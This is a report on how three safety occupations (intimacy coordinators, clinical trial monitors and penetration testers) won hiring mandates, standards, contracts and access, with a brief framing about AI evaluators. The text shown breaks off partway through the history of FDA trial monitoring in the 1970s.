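# How quickly new safety occupations gain institutional authority, and what this suggests for AI evaluators

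## The three occupations and what counts as authority

A safety occupation is one whose members protect people from harm that a more powerful organisation might cause in its ordinary business. Food inspectors, mine inspectors and lifeguards are long-established examples. The industry is nearly always older than the occupation, so its budgets, schedules and habits formed without safety practitioners. When the first practitioners arrive, nothing obliges anyone to hire them, show them the work or act on what they find.

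Film and television drama is a recent case. Emily Meade, an actor in the HBO series *The Deuce*, pointed out that a child on set must have a chaperone, an animal must have a handler, and even a trivial stunt requires a stunt coordinator. For a sex scene, an actor could expect at most a "closed set", limited to the necessary crew, and crews did not always observe even that. Sørensen (2022) quotes Meade in *Sex and safety on set*, a study of British and American productions based on interviews with the first intimacy coordinators and on contracts, insurance policies and risk assessments. Contracts were vague, scripts changed late, and directors often decided on the day of filming what a scene would involve.

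Drug companies likewise tested medicines on people before there were clinical monitors to check the trial records, and companies ran computer networks before there were penetration testers to break into them with permission. Both jobs now have rules behind them, as intimacy coordination does. AI evaluators, the people or organisations that measure what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, are at an earlier stage. So are AI red-teamers, the evaluators who deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. How the three older roles won authority, and how long it took, is some evidence about what the AI roles can expect.

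### Three working days

An intimacy coordinator plans and oversees nude and simulated sex scenes and checks that performers consent to them. Much of the job happens before filming. The coordinator goes through the scene with the director, producer and actors until they agree on what it contains. They then agree with the camera and lighting crews on which angles to use, and with wardrobe on what will cover the actors during and between takes. In rehearsal, Ita O'Brien, who pioneered the role in Britain, has the actors talk the scene through and agree on touch before they act it. The coordinator also sees to kneepads and mats, and objects to sexually charged language on set. The production company hires the coordinator, and although the role mainly protects performers, it also benefits the production. O'Brien told Sørensen that a major star getting hurt or walking off would cause catastrophic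 costs and delays.

A clinical monitor, often called a clinical research associate in the industry, works for the company or public body that runs a drug trial (the sponsor) or for a contractor the sponsor hires. On a typical day, the monitor visits one of the participating hospitals and compares patients' files with what the hospital entered in the trial's database. The monitor checks that each participant signed the consent form before the first trial procedure and met the entry criteria, that doctors reported serious side effects on time, and that the count of study drug on the shelf matches the records. The monitor then goes over any discrepancies with the doctor in charge and writes a report to the sponsor. This work protects the participants, as well as later patients who would otherwise take a drug that regulators had approved on bad data.

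A penetration tester attacks a computer system, with its owner's authorisation, to find its weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines the work as attempting to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The tester works from a written scope that lists which systems they may touch and when, because the same acts without permission are a crime. The tester looks for an unpatched server or a guessable password, uses it to see how far into the system it leads, keeps evidence, and writes up the weaknesses with advice on repair. The system's owner hires the tester and is the first to benefit, followed by the people whose records or services depend on the system. NCSC compares a test to a blood-pressure check at the doctor's. The two are also alike in that most people can skip them.

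In all three cases the organisation that could do the harm, or fail to prevent it, pays the person who checks. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the emerging trade of checking AI systems, sets out the usual terms. In first-party assessment, a company assesses its own products or practices. In second-party assessment, an outsider does so under contract with the company, and in third-party assessment the reviewers have no such contract. By these definitions, none of the three occupations is third-party. In AI, however, people commonly call any evaluator outside the developer a "third-party evaluator", and this report uses the term in that looser sense from here on. How independent such an evaluator is depends on who pays and on who controls access and publication.

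Coordinators' loyalty depends partly on who pays them. Adelaide Waldrop, a British coordinator, described the role as neutral and as an agent for the actor who also safeguards the integrity of the production. Coordinators work production by production, and a producer who found one troublesome could hire another next time unless a rule or union prevented it. This casts doubt on the claim by Waldrop and the American coordinator Claire Warden that coordinators can speak up because their own future employment is not at stake.

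### Standard, certification, accreditation, licence, use requirement

People use these five terms loosely, and the differences decide what an occupation has actually won.

For an electrician in England, the national wiring rules are a *standard*, meaning a written, agreed description of how to do the work or what its practitioners must know. The electrician passes an examination on those rules and receives a certificate. This is *certification*, formal recognition that a person is competent. A scheme operator inspects the electrician's firm and lists it as meeting the standard. This is *accreditation*, formal recognition of an organisation. English law also requires private landlords to have a qualified person inspect their properties' wiring at least every five years. This is a *use requirement*, meaning a rule, contract or law that obliges an organisation to engage someone in the role.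 England does not require electricians to hold a *licence*, legal permission without which nobody may do the work, but many American states do.

A use requirement obliges customers to use an occupation's services, while a licence restricts who may provide them. An occupation can have either without the other. For a safety role the use requirement is usually more valuable, because a licence keeps out unqualified people but doesn't oblige anyone to hire qualified ones.

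These terms are not used consistently. Groves and colleagues reserve "certification" for people and "accreditation" for organisations, yet the Law Society of England and Wales offers "accreditation" to individual family lawyers. Groves and colleagues also define a standard as a document that an established body has approved. Young occupations usually can't meet that definition, because the first written standard in a new field tends to come from a few practitioners or a union. Groves and colleagues distinguish three types of standard: technical standards set precise specifications for a product, safety standards set requirements to prevent harm, and process standards describe how to carry out the work. New safety occupations mostly begin with process standards.

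The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that about 29% of American workers in 2008 were legally required to have a licence to do their jobs (cited in Klee, 2013). People who cannot meet the education and training requirements may not lawfully practise, so each requirement is also a barrier to entry. An occupation that seeks licensing therefore invites the suspicion that it wants less competition.

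### Four powers

Institutional authority is the recognised power of a role, whoever holds it. Penetration testing, for example, has authority when an unknown tester gets the same attention from a company that a famous security researcher can get by reputation. This power has four parts, and a role can have some without the others.

Practitioners must first be hired, which a use requirement secures, and then they need access to the work. The coordinator needs the script in advance and a place on the closed set, the monitor needs the patients' hospital records, and the tester needs a scope wide enough to include the systems most likely to fail. An organisation can meet a duty to hire and then undermine it by restricting access, for instance by leaving its most fragile server out of the test.

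Being heard means someone with the power to change things has to respond. A monitor's report goes to a sponsor that can demand corrections from the hospital. A tester's report goes to a client who may or may not fix the holes it describes. On set, being heard depends largely on rank. Waldrop gave the example of an 18-year-old actress who would have to tell an acclaimed 60-year-old director that a scene makes her uncomfortable.

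The power to stop the work is the strongest form of authority and the rarest. A lifeguard can clear a pool, but the three occupations here mostly lack that power. The coordinators Sørensen interviewed described negotiating, advocating and calling out bad conduct, but the decision to halt rests with the performer, who can withdraw consent, or with the director. A monitor can recommend closing a trial site, but the sponsor, an ethics committee or a regulator closes it. A tester can stop the test, but the owner decides whether the vulnerable system stays online. In each case the specialist gives reasons to stop and someone else decides, so the specialist's influence depends on how hard those reasons are to ignore.

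### Milestones that leave a date

Authority itself has no start date. Six events on the way to it usually do, and they make it possible to compare occupations:

- the first named practitioner, meaning the earliest person on record whom an organisation engaged to do this job;
- the first use requirement;
- the first written standard;
- the first accreditation or certification;
- the first binding contract or law, meaning one that somebody outside the organisation can enforce;
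- the first licence.

The second and fifth items differ in who can withdraw the requirement. HBO's 2018 rule making intimacy coordinators mandatory on its productions was a use requirement, but HBO had written the rule and could have dropped it. A producer cannot drop a union contract or a statute on its own. Sometimes one event counts as two items, as when a regulator's first rule on a subject is already law, and sometimes an occupation never reaches the last item.

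The list of firsts doesn't show how widely each one spread, so one broadcaster's policy looks the same as an industry-wide rule unless we also count the employers each covers. The dates are a fairly good guide to whether practitioners get hired, a weaker guide to their access, and almost no guide to whether they are heard. The selection of cases is also biased, because intimacy coordination, clinical monitoring and penetration testing all gained some authority. Would-be occupations that faded after their first few practitioners left few dates behind, so comparing three successes will make the path look smoother than it is.

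### Where the idea of a sequence comes from

Everett Hughes's *Men and Their Work* (1958) supplied the basic terms sociologists use to discuss how occupations acquire authority. In Hughes's account, an occupation claims a licence to do things that other people may not do, as a surgeon may cut into a stranger. This licence is a social permission, much broader than a legal document. If the occupation's members have any solidarity, they also claim a mandate, which is the right to define proper conduct in the matters their work touches, for outsiders as well as for themselves. Penetration testers have a clear licence, since they may break into other people's computers, but their mandate to tell companies how to run their systems is far weaker.

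As the historian Schneewind explains Hughes's pair of ideas, clients cannot know as much about a specialised job as the people who do it, and once society has granted an occupation control of a sphere, its members may tell others what to do there regardless of social rank. Waldrop's example of the young actress and the eminent director tests this directly.

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Wilensky (1964) examined the history of eighteen occupations and found that the steps towards becoming a profession typically came in the same order. People begin to do the work full-time. Early practitioners set up a training school, which eventually joins a university. Local associations form, then national ones. Legal protection comes towards the end, followed by a formal code of ethics.

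In American nursing, one of the eighteen, training schools on Florence Nightingale's model opened in 1873, a national association followed in 1896, and North Carolina passed the first state registration law in 1903. That law reserved the title "registered nurse", but anyone could still nurse for pay without it. New York passed the first law requiring a licence to nurse in 1938, 65 years after the schools opened, and the national code of ethics dates from 1950. Public accountants moved faster on the early steps, with a university business school in 1881, a national association in 1887 and a New York law protecting the title of certified public accountant in 1896. City managers, another of Wilensky's cases, had a first practitioner in Staunton, Virginia, in 1908, an association in 1914 and a code of ethics in 1924. Cities hire them even though the occupation never obtained a licence.

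Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short retrospect on the 1964 article, restated its main theme that very few occupations will gain the authority of medicine or law. On this view, the best basis for claiming such authority is knowledge that is neither so vague that lay people feel they already have it nor so narrow that someone can reduce it to a routine. The occupations here face both dangers. A director may think that tact and common sense are enough for a love scene, and software can already do part of a penetration tester's scanning. Wilensky also found that an orientation towards clients undermines colleagues' control over one another, which is a warning for any safety role whose clients are the organisations it checks. Leaders of professional associations who read the article asked Wilensky to solve their status problem, but Wilensky resisted.

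Andrew Abbott, another Chicago sociologist, raised two objections in *The System of Professions* (1988). The first is that the order varies too much for a single sequence to explain anything. Edinburgh's accountants, for example, had a society with a royal charter in 1854 without any earlier licensing law, and British law still requires a professional qualification only for certain tasks, such as auditing and insolvency work. The second, deeper objection is that a history that follows one occupation at a time leaves out its rivals. Abbott argued that occupations gain ground by competing for control of particular tasks, or "jurisdiction". In the 1920s, psychiatrists tried to take over from lawyers the question of how society should respond to crime. Such contests can end in full control, in subordination, as with nurses under doctors, or in an advisory arrangement, where one occupation may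 comment on another's work but not direct it. Many safety roles start in roughly this advisory position.

Competition between occupations explains intimacy coordination well. Its practitioners came from related occupations and moved into work that had belonged to the director. O'Brien and Warden had both been movement directors in theatre, and Warden also coordinates fights. Competition explains less where an outside power creates the job. *Occupational identity formation in unsaturated spaces* (Micelotta et al., 2026), a historical study of American astronauts, argues that rivalry between occupations is a less useful explanation when the mandate comes from outside, as with the state security agenda that created nuclear scientists. The study concerns how an occupation comes to understand itself, which is narrower than authority, but its argument suggests that clinical monitors, whose position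 rests on a legal duty, had less need to defeat competitors than coordinators did.

An occupation with no such backer has to persuade its customers. *How nascent occupations construct a mandate* (Fayard, Stigliani and Bechky, 2017) examines service designers, who help organisations develop or improve services by working out what customers experience. Service designers could not set themselves apart by skill alone, because competing occupations could claim much of the same expertise. They pointed instead to their values and to daily practices that demonstrated those values: shadowing customers and front-line staff, interviewing people where they use the service, and drawing "journey maps" of each step a user goes through. The paper calls this combination an ethos and concludes that designers needed both parts to define what proper work in their field looks like. Because it covers a single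 occupation that protects nobody from serious harm, the study helps explain how a new occupation gets hired and listened to, but is much less useful for understanding how one gains the power to stop work. Intimacy coordinators had a similar problem, since fight coordinators and movement directors could already choreograph bodies. They added the rule that nobody touches anyone until both actors have agreed to it.

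## Intimacy coordination: a broadcaster's rule, then a union contract

The practice of agreeing on touch before playing a scene came from the theatre. In 2006 Tonia Sina, an American theatre practitioner, wrote about choreographing intimacy on stage. People often trace the occupation of intimacy coordinator to that work, as Berridge and Horeck note in *Intimacy Coordination as a Call to Action* (2025), a study of coordinators in British television. Sørensen dates the first coordinators on film and television sets to 2018, about twelve years after Sina's work.

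Performers knew about the problem all along, but they were badly placed to object. Ita O'Brien told Sørensen that the industry thought a good actor was one who would do anything, and Rachel Flesher, a coordinator on the Netflix series *GLOW*, told the *Washington Post* that an actor's chances of work depended on that willingness. Contracts offered little help. In one that Sørensen reproduces, extras on HBO's *Westworld* accepted in advance full nudity, genital touching, forming "a table-like shape" while naked, and "other assorted acts the Project may require". Theatre actors have weeks of rehearsal in which to raise a worry, but Emily Meade said that television actors sometimes learned the details of a sex scene only 24 hours before filming it.

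In 2016 Lizzy Talbot, who later became an intimacy coordinator, asked members of a Facebook group about their experience of intimate scenes. Talbot recalled that at least nine in ten replies were negative. The group was mostly women, and people with bad experiences had more reason to answer, so the figure can't be generalized to all actors. Others were doing similar research elsewhere at about the same time, but producers didn't have to act on any of it.

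### One actor's request

In October 2017, newspapers published allegations of sexual harassment and assault against the producer Harvey Weinstein. The actor Alyssa Milano then invited people to reply "me too", a phrase the activist Tarana Burke had used for years. Within days, the replies made abuse in film and television a public issue.

Meade played a prostitute who becomes a porn actor in *The Deuce*, HBO's drama about the New York sex trade in the 1970s. Before returning for the second season, she asked for someone to oversee her sex scenes, citing their content, the new attention to abuse after #MeToo, and the lack of any equivalent to a stunt coordinator. HBO hired Alicia Rodis, who had worked as a movement director in the theatre and had co-founded Intimacy Directors International, an American organisation for people doing this work on stage.

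Meade had leverage that most performers lack. She was a leading actor in a continuing series, so losing her would have been expensive, and a drama about pornography could hardly drop its sex scenes. Hiring one specialist was probably the cheapest way for HBO to meet her request. In October 2018, a year after #MeToo began, HBO required a coordinator on all its productions with sex, nudity or physical intimacy. David Simon, the writer and producer of *The Deuce*, told *Rolling Stone* that he would not work on a show without one again. His endorsement probably carried more weight with other producers than a coordinator's would have, because the new role limited the freedom of producers like him.

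HBO's rule that its productions hire intimacy coordinators was the first such requirement on screen. It came before the American actors' union had written any standard for the work, and before the industry had agreed on what a coordinator had to know. O'Brien's Intimacy on Set in Britain and Rodis's organisation in the United States, both of which Sørensen dates to 2018, filled that gap by training and certifying people themselves.

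### Why producers went along

Sørensen argues that HBO adopted the rule, rather than treating Rodis as a favour to one actor, and that other companies quickly followed, because the role reduced several risks to producers at once. A performer with a grievance might sue, walk off during filming, or tell a newspaper. John Bucher's 2019 production guide to filming sex and nudity presented such scenes to producers as a potential legal and economic liability, and Weinstein's conviction in February 2020 reminded them that the legal danger was real. Companies also needed to be seen to take their duty of care seriously, and Sørensen remarks that a cynic would notice how quickly HBO promoted its rule as a news story.

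In Europe, some of the pressure came from public film funders. From 2019 the British Film Institute required funding applicants to sign its principles on preventing harassment and bullying, and productions that broke them could not compete for BAFTA awards. In March 2020 the Danish Film Institute began requiring the productions it funds to report on gender and diversity. As Sørensen describes them, none of these conditions requires an intimacy coordinator. But a producer who must convince a funder that the set will be safe has a reason to hire one.

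Sørensen adds a commercial cause. Streaming services don't have to keep adult material for late in the evening, so they can make drama for an "18" certificate from the start, and explicit series help them compete for subscribers. More explicit drama means more scenes that need coordinating. This explains the scale of the demand better than its timing. Explicit television had been growing since the 1990s, and *Game of Thrones* began in 2011, so #MeToo fits the timing much better.

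Sørensen did not interview the HBO executives who wrote the rule, so their motives are an inference, though a plausible one, partly because the actors' union later used the same argument to sell the role to producers. SAG-AFTRA's *Standards and Protocols for the Use of Intimacy Coordinators* (2021) tells production companies that a coordinator "helps to reduce financial, insurance or market related risks" and avoids delays. This argument has a drawback for coordinators, because a company that wants protection from lawsuits and bad press gets much of it by having a coordinator on the payroll, whether or not anyone on the set listens to that person.

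### The union writes the job down

SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 American actors, broadcasters and other performers. In July 2019 it began formally collaborating with Intimacy Directors International, and on 29 January 2020 it issued the occupation's first industry-wide standards in the United States. Fortune (2020) reported that the standards were meant to combat sexual harassment on set. The union drafted them with working coordinators, including representatives of Rodis's organisation and the Intimacy Professionals Association, according to its *Intimacy Coordinator Standards & Protocols*. Rodis said that a growing number of productions and studios had already field-tested the protocols (TVNewsCheck, *SAG-AFTRA Unveils Standards Protocols For Intimacy Coordinators*). The union was therefore writing down a practice that had run for more than a year under HBO's rule, which is easier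 to agree on than an untried scheme.

The April 2021 edition largely describes the routine that coordinators already followed, from the first meeting with the director to the closed set. It also ties their work to the nudity rider, the part of an actor's contract that sets out what the actor will show and do. The coordinator meets each performer alone before rehearsal to confirm consent to the rider's wording, then checks that the consent continues throughout filming. It covers both what the audience will see the actors do and how they achieve the effect. Afterwards the coordinator may check that the final cut matches the rider. This process standard is voluntary. SAG-AFTRA stated its belief that productions should hire coordinators for nudity and simulated sex, but left the decision to the productions.

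The union's 2020 contract with the studios brought what SAG-AFTRA called historic improvements for people working nude or in simulated sex scenes, including better rules on notice and consent and new protections at auditions. It did not include a duty to hire an intimacy coordinator, which came in the next contract.

On 29 April 2021 SAG-AFTRA announced that it would accredit training programmes and create a registry of qualified intimacy coordinators, as Backstage reported in *SAG-AFTRA To Create Intimacy Coordinator Database*. By then the job was familiar enough that *Saturday Night Live* had made a sketch about it. The union first accredited seven programmes, five in North America and two covering Britain, Australia and New Zealand, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Accredits 7 Intimacy Coordinator Training Programs*.

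SAG-AFTRA's *Recommended Standards for Qualifications, Training & Vetting of Intimacy Coordinators* (2023) sets the criteria for training programmes. A programme must give at least 75 hours of instruction. Its lead trainer must have worked at least 200 days as a coordinator on SAG-AFTRA productions and must personally teach at least 60% of the course. The union reviews each programme every two years. The occupation had reached film sets only in 2018, so few people outside the first cohort could have worked 200 days. The criteria therefore gave that cohort a good deal of control over who trained the next one.

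TheWrap reported that the registry opened with 40 coordinators from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and five more on a waiting list called the "pre-registry". Being listed is closer to certification than to accreditation, the term TheWrap uses, because the registry recognises individuals. To join, a coordinator needed 60 days' work in the role on union productions. The union had kept that number low because of the pandemic and planned to raise it to 75 from 2024. The pre-registry required 25 days. Applicants also had to show recent training in nine areas, from movement coaching to mental health first aid, attend a yearly union conference, and agree to a criminal-record check going back 13 years.

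Producers do not have to hire from the registry, which is a weakness for performers because their coordinator may have no recognised training. But if producers could hire only from the registry, newcomers who need 60 days on union productions to join it could never work those days.

### "Best efforts"

The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains for the American studios and streamers. After a strike of nearly four months, the AMPTP and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, added a clause on intimacy coordinators to their *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023). For scenes involving nudity or sex acts, the producer "will use best efforts to engage an Intimacy Coordinator". For other scenes, the producer must consider in good faith any request for one from a performer or the performer's representative. The producer may not retaliate against a performer for asking.

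This was the first binding rule, because the union can pursue a studio that ignores the clause for breach of contract. But the clause is weaker than HBO's rule. American courts treat "best efforts" as a real obligation but disagree about how much it requires, and a producer who searched seriously and found nobody available would probably have met it. The clause also doesn't mention the registry or any qualification, so the producer decides who counts as an intimacy coordinator.

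The shortage of coordinators may explain why the wording is so soft. The registry began with 40 names, while the contract covered film and television production across the United States. A strict requirement to hire a coordinator would have shut down some productions that couldn't find a qualified person or, more likely, pushed them to give the title to whoever was available. Under the same contract, producers recommend that the industry's harassment training for crews also cover good practice in nude and simulated sex scenes, so at least some of this knowledge would reach sets without a coordinator.

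The contract was more exact about notice. A producer must tell a background actor about expected nudity or sex acts at least 48 hours before the call time, or as early as practicable if the actor is hired later. A background actor who doesn't get proper notice may refuse the scene and still collect a full day's pay, although the producer can assign other work that day. Claire Warden had complained to Sørensen in 2019 that the industry did not even stipulate that sex on screen had to be simulated. According to a footnote in the contract, the union and the producers confirmed during the 2020 negotiations that their contracts had never permitted a producer to ask a background actor for real sex acts. Warden's complaint was still a fair description of how little people on set knew about the rules.

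### A contract for the coordinators themselves

By the end of 2023, actors had a contractual claim to a coordinator, but coordinators had no union contract of their own. They negotiated terms with each producer, job by job, in short agreements called deal memos. In September 2024, SAG-AFTRA asked the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections, to hold a vote among coordinators working for AMPTP companies. The coordinators voted to join the union in November.

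SAG-AFTRA's campaign page for the vote gives 99% in favour, while its formal announcement gives 100%. The two pages describe the vote in almost identical sentences, so one of the numbers is probably a slip. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood intimacy coordinators unanimously vote to unionize under SAG-AFTRA* also gives 100%, so that figure is better supported.

Winning the vote froze existing conditions during negotiations, so producers could no longer change a coordinator's pay, overtime or closed-set guidelines on their own. But coordinators had all struck individual deals, so the freeze preserved different terms for each of them (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The union then set up a bargaining committee, chaired by Rodis, and invited any coordinator who had worked on at least one AMPTP production to help draw up the demands, whether or not they had joined the union.

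The result was the occupation's first collective agreement. SAG-AFTRA's national board ratified it unanimously, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Unanimously Ratifies First-Ever Intimacy Coordinator Agreement*. The union announced it on 18 December 2025, according to *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies the First Intimacy Coordinator Agreement*, a post by the training company CINTIMA. The agreement applies to scripted dramas, except serials such as soap operas, that began filming in the United States for AMPTP producers on or after 22 February 2026.

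*2025 SAG-AFTRA Intimacy Coordinator Agreement*, published by the payroll firm GreenSlate, lists minimum rates of $1,175 a day or $4,113 for a five-day week, about $823 a day. Overtime at one and a half times the hourly rate starts after eight hours in a day or 40 in a week. Producers also pay into the actors' pension and health plans. Minimums rise by the same percentage as actors' pay, and the agreement expires on the same date as the actors' main contracts, which ties the bargaining power of a very small occupation to that of a very large one.

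The contract gives preparation weaker protection. Much of the job happens before filming, but coordinators earn only the rate they can negotiate for preparation outside the guaranteed days or weeks. A producer who wants to save money still has an incentive to bring the coordinator in late.

The access terms matter more to the coordinator's authority than the pay. A producer must give the coordinator the final nudity riders, the studio's own guidelines for nude and simulated sex scenes, and "visual access" to the performance. A coordinator needs the rider to know what the actor agreed to, and needs to see the scene, at least on a monitor, to tell whether the director is keeping to it. Coordinators had to bargain for this basic access seven years after HBO's rule, which suggests that some producers had been hiring them without giving them the means to check anything.

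The deal's terms, as TheWrap reports them, cover coordinators whom a producer has already hired, although the article's subheading describes the deal as guaranteeing a coordinator's presence for sex scenes. The duty to hire one remains in the actors' contract, where the standard is still best efforts.

The next actors' contract, which SAG-AFTRA members approved on 4 June 2026, extended that standard to background actors. From 1 July, producers must use best efforts to engage a coordinator for scenes in which background actors appear nude or simulate sex, and background actors may ask for access to the coordinator without fear of retaliation, Hochfeld (2026) reports in *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract*. If a producer has engaged a coordinator for the principal actors, background actors may ask to see the same person, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026).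 Producers also may not ask stand-ins, who take an actor's place while the crew sets up a shot, to work nude or simulate sex.

The *Westworld* contract shows how much background actors needed this protection. Katharine Hardman, a British coordinator, told Berridge and Horeck that sets are still so hierarchical that extras in a sex scene can wait for hours while everyone attends to the star. Background actors, who have the least power on set, were the last performers to get a contractual claim to an intimacy coordinator's protection, nearly eight years after HBO made its rule.

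### What the role still lacks

None of these documents gives a coordinator the power to stop a scene. The 2021 protocols require coordinators to advocate, liaise, advise and confirm consent, and to ensure continued consent "while minimizing interference in production flow". Those last two requirements conflict when an actor hesitates while the crew is waiting. The published summaries of the 2026 agreement describe new rights to see and to read, but no right to stop a scene.

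The performer holds the power to refuse, and a background actor, for example, can turn down a scene and still receive a full day's pay. There is a good case for this because intimacy coordination is meant to ensure that performers decide what happens to their own bodies, and a coordinator who could overrule a willing actor would take away some of that control. The counterargument is that many performers can't use their power to refuse in practice because they fear losing future work. A narrower rule could meet both concerns by letting a coordinator who doubts that an actor still consents pause the scene and ask in private. Many coordinators doubtless do this already when the director allows it.

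The 2023 ban on retaliation covers a performer who asks for a coordinator, but it does not protect a coordinator who displeases a director. No American licence restricts who may use the title either, so people outside the union's registry can call themselves intimacy coordinators.

The American rules are also all private agreements, so they do not bind producers who have not signed with SAG-AFTRA. British coordinators organised earlier than the Americans, founding a branch of Bectu, the union for behind-the-camera workers, in August 2020. Robbie Taylor Hunt, a coordinator, said that because the job is so solitary, people had not known what colleagues earned or how productions treated them. Berridge and Horeck report that members have used the branch to establish rates of pay, share advice and draft guidelines on what a production should do when it engages a coordinator. These guidelines are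 not binding on producers, unlike the clauses in the American agreements.

European film funders have come closest to public regulation, through grant conditions that concern harassment generally. In April 2025, a French National Assembly inquiry into abuse in film and the performing arts recommended tighter rules for intimate scenes, but its recommendation does not oblige anyone to hire a coordinator.

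### Late, junior and sometimes decorative

Berridge and Horeck interviewed twelve coordinators working in television between 2021 and 2023. The sample is small, the interviewees recommended one another, and the researchers say they wanted to support the profession. The coordinators were also describing British sets before the American contracts of 2023 and 2026. But they had an interest in presenting their occupation as a success and little reason to exaggerate its weakness, so their complaints deserve some weight.

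Vanessa Coffey said that productions often call coordinators in very late, or only once a problem has arisen. Some coordinators were on set for a single day, with no time to talk to the cast beforehand. Talbot said that the cost of each minute of filming puts pressure on actors, "urgency as a form of coercion", which the coordinator then has to manage. Coordinators who are hired late therefore have to raise objections during filming, when changing a scene costs much more than it would have earlier.

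Coordinators are also junior. They work as a department of one, in support of the director's vision, and they told Berridge and Horeck that what they could achieve depended on others' willingness to work with them. Coordinators who were younger, less experienced or from marginalised groups faced most of the resistance, which suggests that authority depended partly on the person as well as the role. But interviewees said that colleagues on set appreciated the job more as it became established.

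Some coordinators felt that a production had hired them to tick a box. Berridge and Horeck connect this with "carewashing", other scholars' term for companies using the language of care to improve their image while avoiding reform. Taylor Hunt objected to news articles that present coordinators as the people stopping #MeToo, because readers conclude that someone is now standing in the corner watching the men. Talbot similarly said that the profession has failed if people on set see the coordinator as the advocate charging in, because everyone's standards need to rise.

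The interviews also give the best picture of what happens when an actor says no. Coffey explained that actors agree to a scene in conversation, then change their minds when they walk onto the set and see everyone watching. Coordinators therefore watch for hesitation and body language as well as words, and follow the filming on the monitor. When an actor withdraws consent, the coordinator quickly looks for another way to play the scene that respects the new limit and still gives the director what the story needs. A coordinator who can offer a workable alternative in a few minutes has some practical influence over a director, even without formal power to stop filming.

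### Objections from actors and directors

Actors have made the best-known objections. Sean Bean told *The Times* in 2022 that a coordinator would inhibit him and reduce lovemaking to a technical exercise. Gwyneth Paltrow told *Vanity Fair* in 2025 she had asked the coordinator on *Marty Supreme* to step back, and that she would feel stifled as an artist if someone told her where a hand was going to go. Mikey Madison, the star of *Anora*, has said the filmmakers offered her a coordinator, but she and her co-star decided to keep the set small instead.

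Rachel Zegler, who had worked with a coordinator on *West Side Story* as a newcomer, answered Bean publicly that spontaneity in intimate scenes can be unsafe. O'Brien replies that settling the movements in advance improves performances, because actors can then keep their own private ways of being intimate out of the scene and concentrate on the character. Rehearsed fights can look spontaneous on screen, and there is no obvious reason why rehearsed sex should not. But Bean and Paltrow were describing how they work best, and the fight comparison doesn't show that they are wrong about that.

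Directors object to losing control. The actor and producer Michael Douglas told the *Radio Times* in 2024 that coordinators felt like executives taking control away from filmmakers. Coordinators answer this objection in two ways. Adelaide Waldrop told a round table at the Glasgow Film Festival in 2019 that directors had used unrestricted creativity as a licence to get away with anything, and that people would think a director mad to film a fight without a fight coordinator. The union's protocols are far more accommodating. Under them, the coordinator is a resource for realising the director's vision and choreographs movement only if the director asks. This approach probably made the role easier for directors to accept, but it also placed the coordinator below them on artistic questions, and almost any question on a film set can be presented as an artistic one.

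Paltrow and Madison could decline a coordinator's help because they were leads. A performer's right to decline suits an occupation built on consent, but it is less reassuring for an unknown actor whose director plainly dislikes coordinators. HBO's rule spares that actor the decision, because the production must hire a coordinator whatever anyone prefers. The SAG-AFTRA clause forbids a producer to punish an actor for requesting a coordinator, but it doesn't cover pressure to work without one.

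## Clinical trial monitoring: a legal duty placed on the sponsor

In 1963, American law made drug companies responsible for monitoring their trials, before clinical monitors had a professional association, a certificate or a written standard. Intimacy coordinators had to persuade producers that their job was worth paying for, but clinical monitors mostly did not have to persuade drug companies, which needed someone to carry out their legal duty. But the law has never required monitors to hold a licence, and it gives them no power over the doctors whose records they check.

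### Samples and letters

In the 1950s companies often tested drugs so informally that there was no trial to monitor. William Goodrich, former chief counsel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, recalled that a company physician would visit local doctors with free samples and ask them to report how they liked the drug. A doctor might write back that eight patients had taken it and got along fine, and the company would submit such letters as its evidence. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the agency's historian, Junod, quotes Goodrich calling the industry's talk of expensive research "all baloney". A 1938 law had given FDA the right to see safety data before a drug went on sale, but it did not specify what tests a company must run.

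Thalidomide changed the politics of drug regulation. In 1961 doctors discovered that this sedative, popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. The concerns of an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market, but its American sponsor had sent samples to thousands of doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. According to Junod, more than a dozen affected babies were born in the United States as a result. Kelsey remembered that after five or six years of fighting over new drug laws, the opposition "suddenly melted away".

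The Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962 required companies to prove that a new drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and to obtain consent from the people they tested it on. FDA's 1963 rules required a sponsor to file an application before shipping an unapproved drug to the doctors, called clinical investigators, who would test it. The rules also gave the sponsor primary responsibility for monitoring what those investigators did.

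This was the occupation's first use requirement. It was legally binding from the start, though vague. Sponsors had to monitor trials, but FDA did not require anyone to check investigators' reports against patients' files, which is now the core of the job.

### What inspectors found in the 1970s

For almost ten years, FDA hardly checked whether sponsors were monitoring their trials. Before 1972 it had inspected only about 40 clinical investigators, all of whom it already suspected of wrongdoing. In a special survey from July 1972 to June 1974, it inspected 15 sponsors and 155 of their investigators. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results and concluded that FDA was not adequately protecting test subjects or the public (GAO, 1976).

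Of the 155 investigators, 115 (74%) had broken at least one requirement. Half could not properly account for the experimental drug they had received, 35% had broken the rules on patients' consent, 28% had departed from the protocol (the detailed plan for the trial), and 23% kept inaccurate records. One investigator who was testing an appetite suppressant on 60 people had no contact with any of them. Another, in a trial of an antibiotic, told the inspector that the study was insignificant because experience had already shown that the drug worked.

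Monitors were sometimes part of the problem. In a trial of a vaginal cream, an investigator who had skipped required laboratory tests on 40% of patients said the sponsor's monitor had verbally approved this. FDA inspected nine investigators in that trial, and all had broken at least one rule. The agency told the sponsor that few of them knew they had to keep track of the drug, which it took as a sign of poor monitoring.

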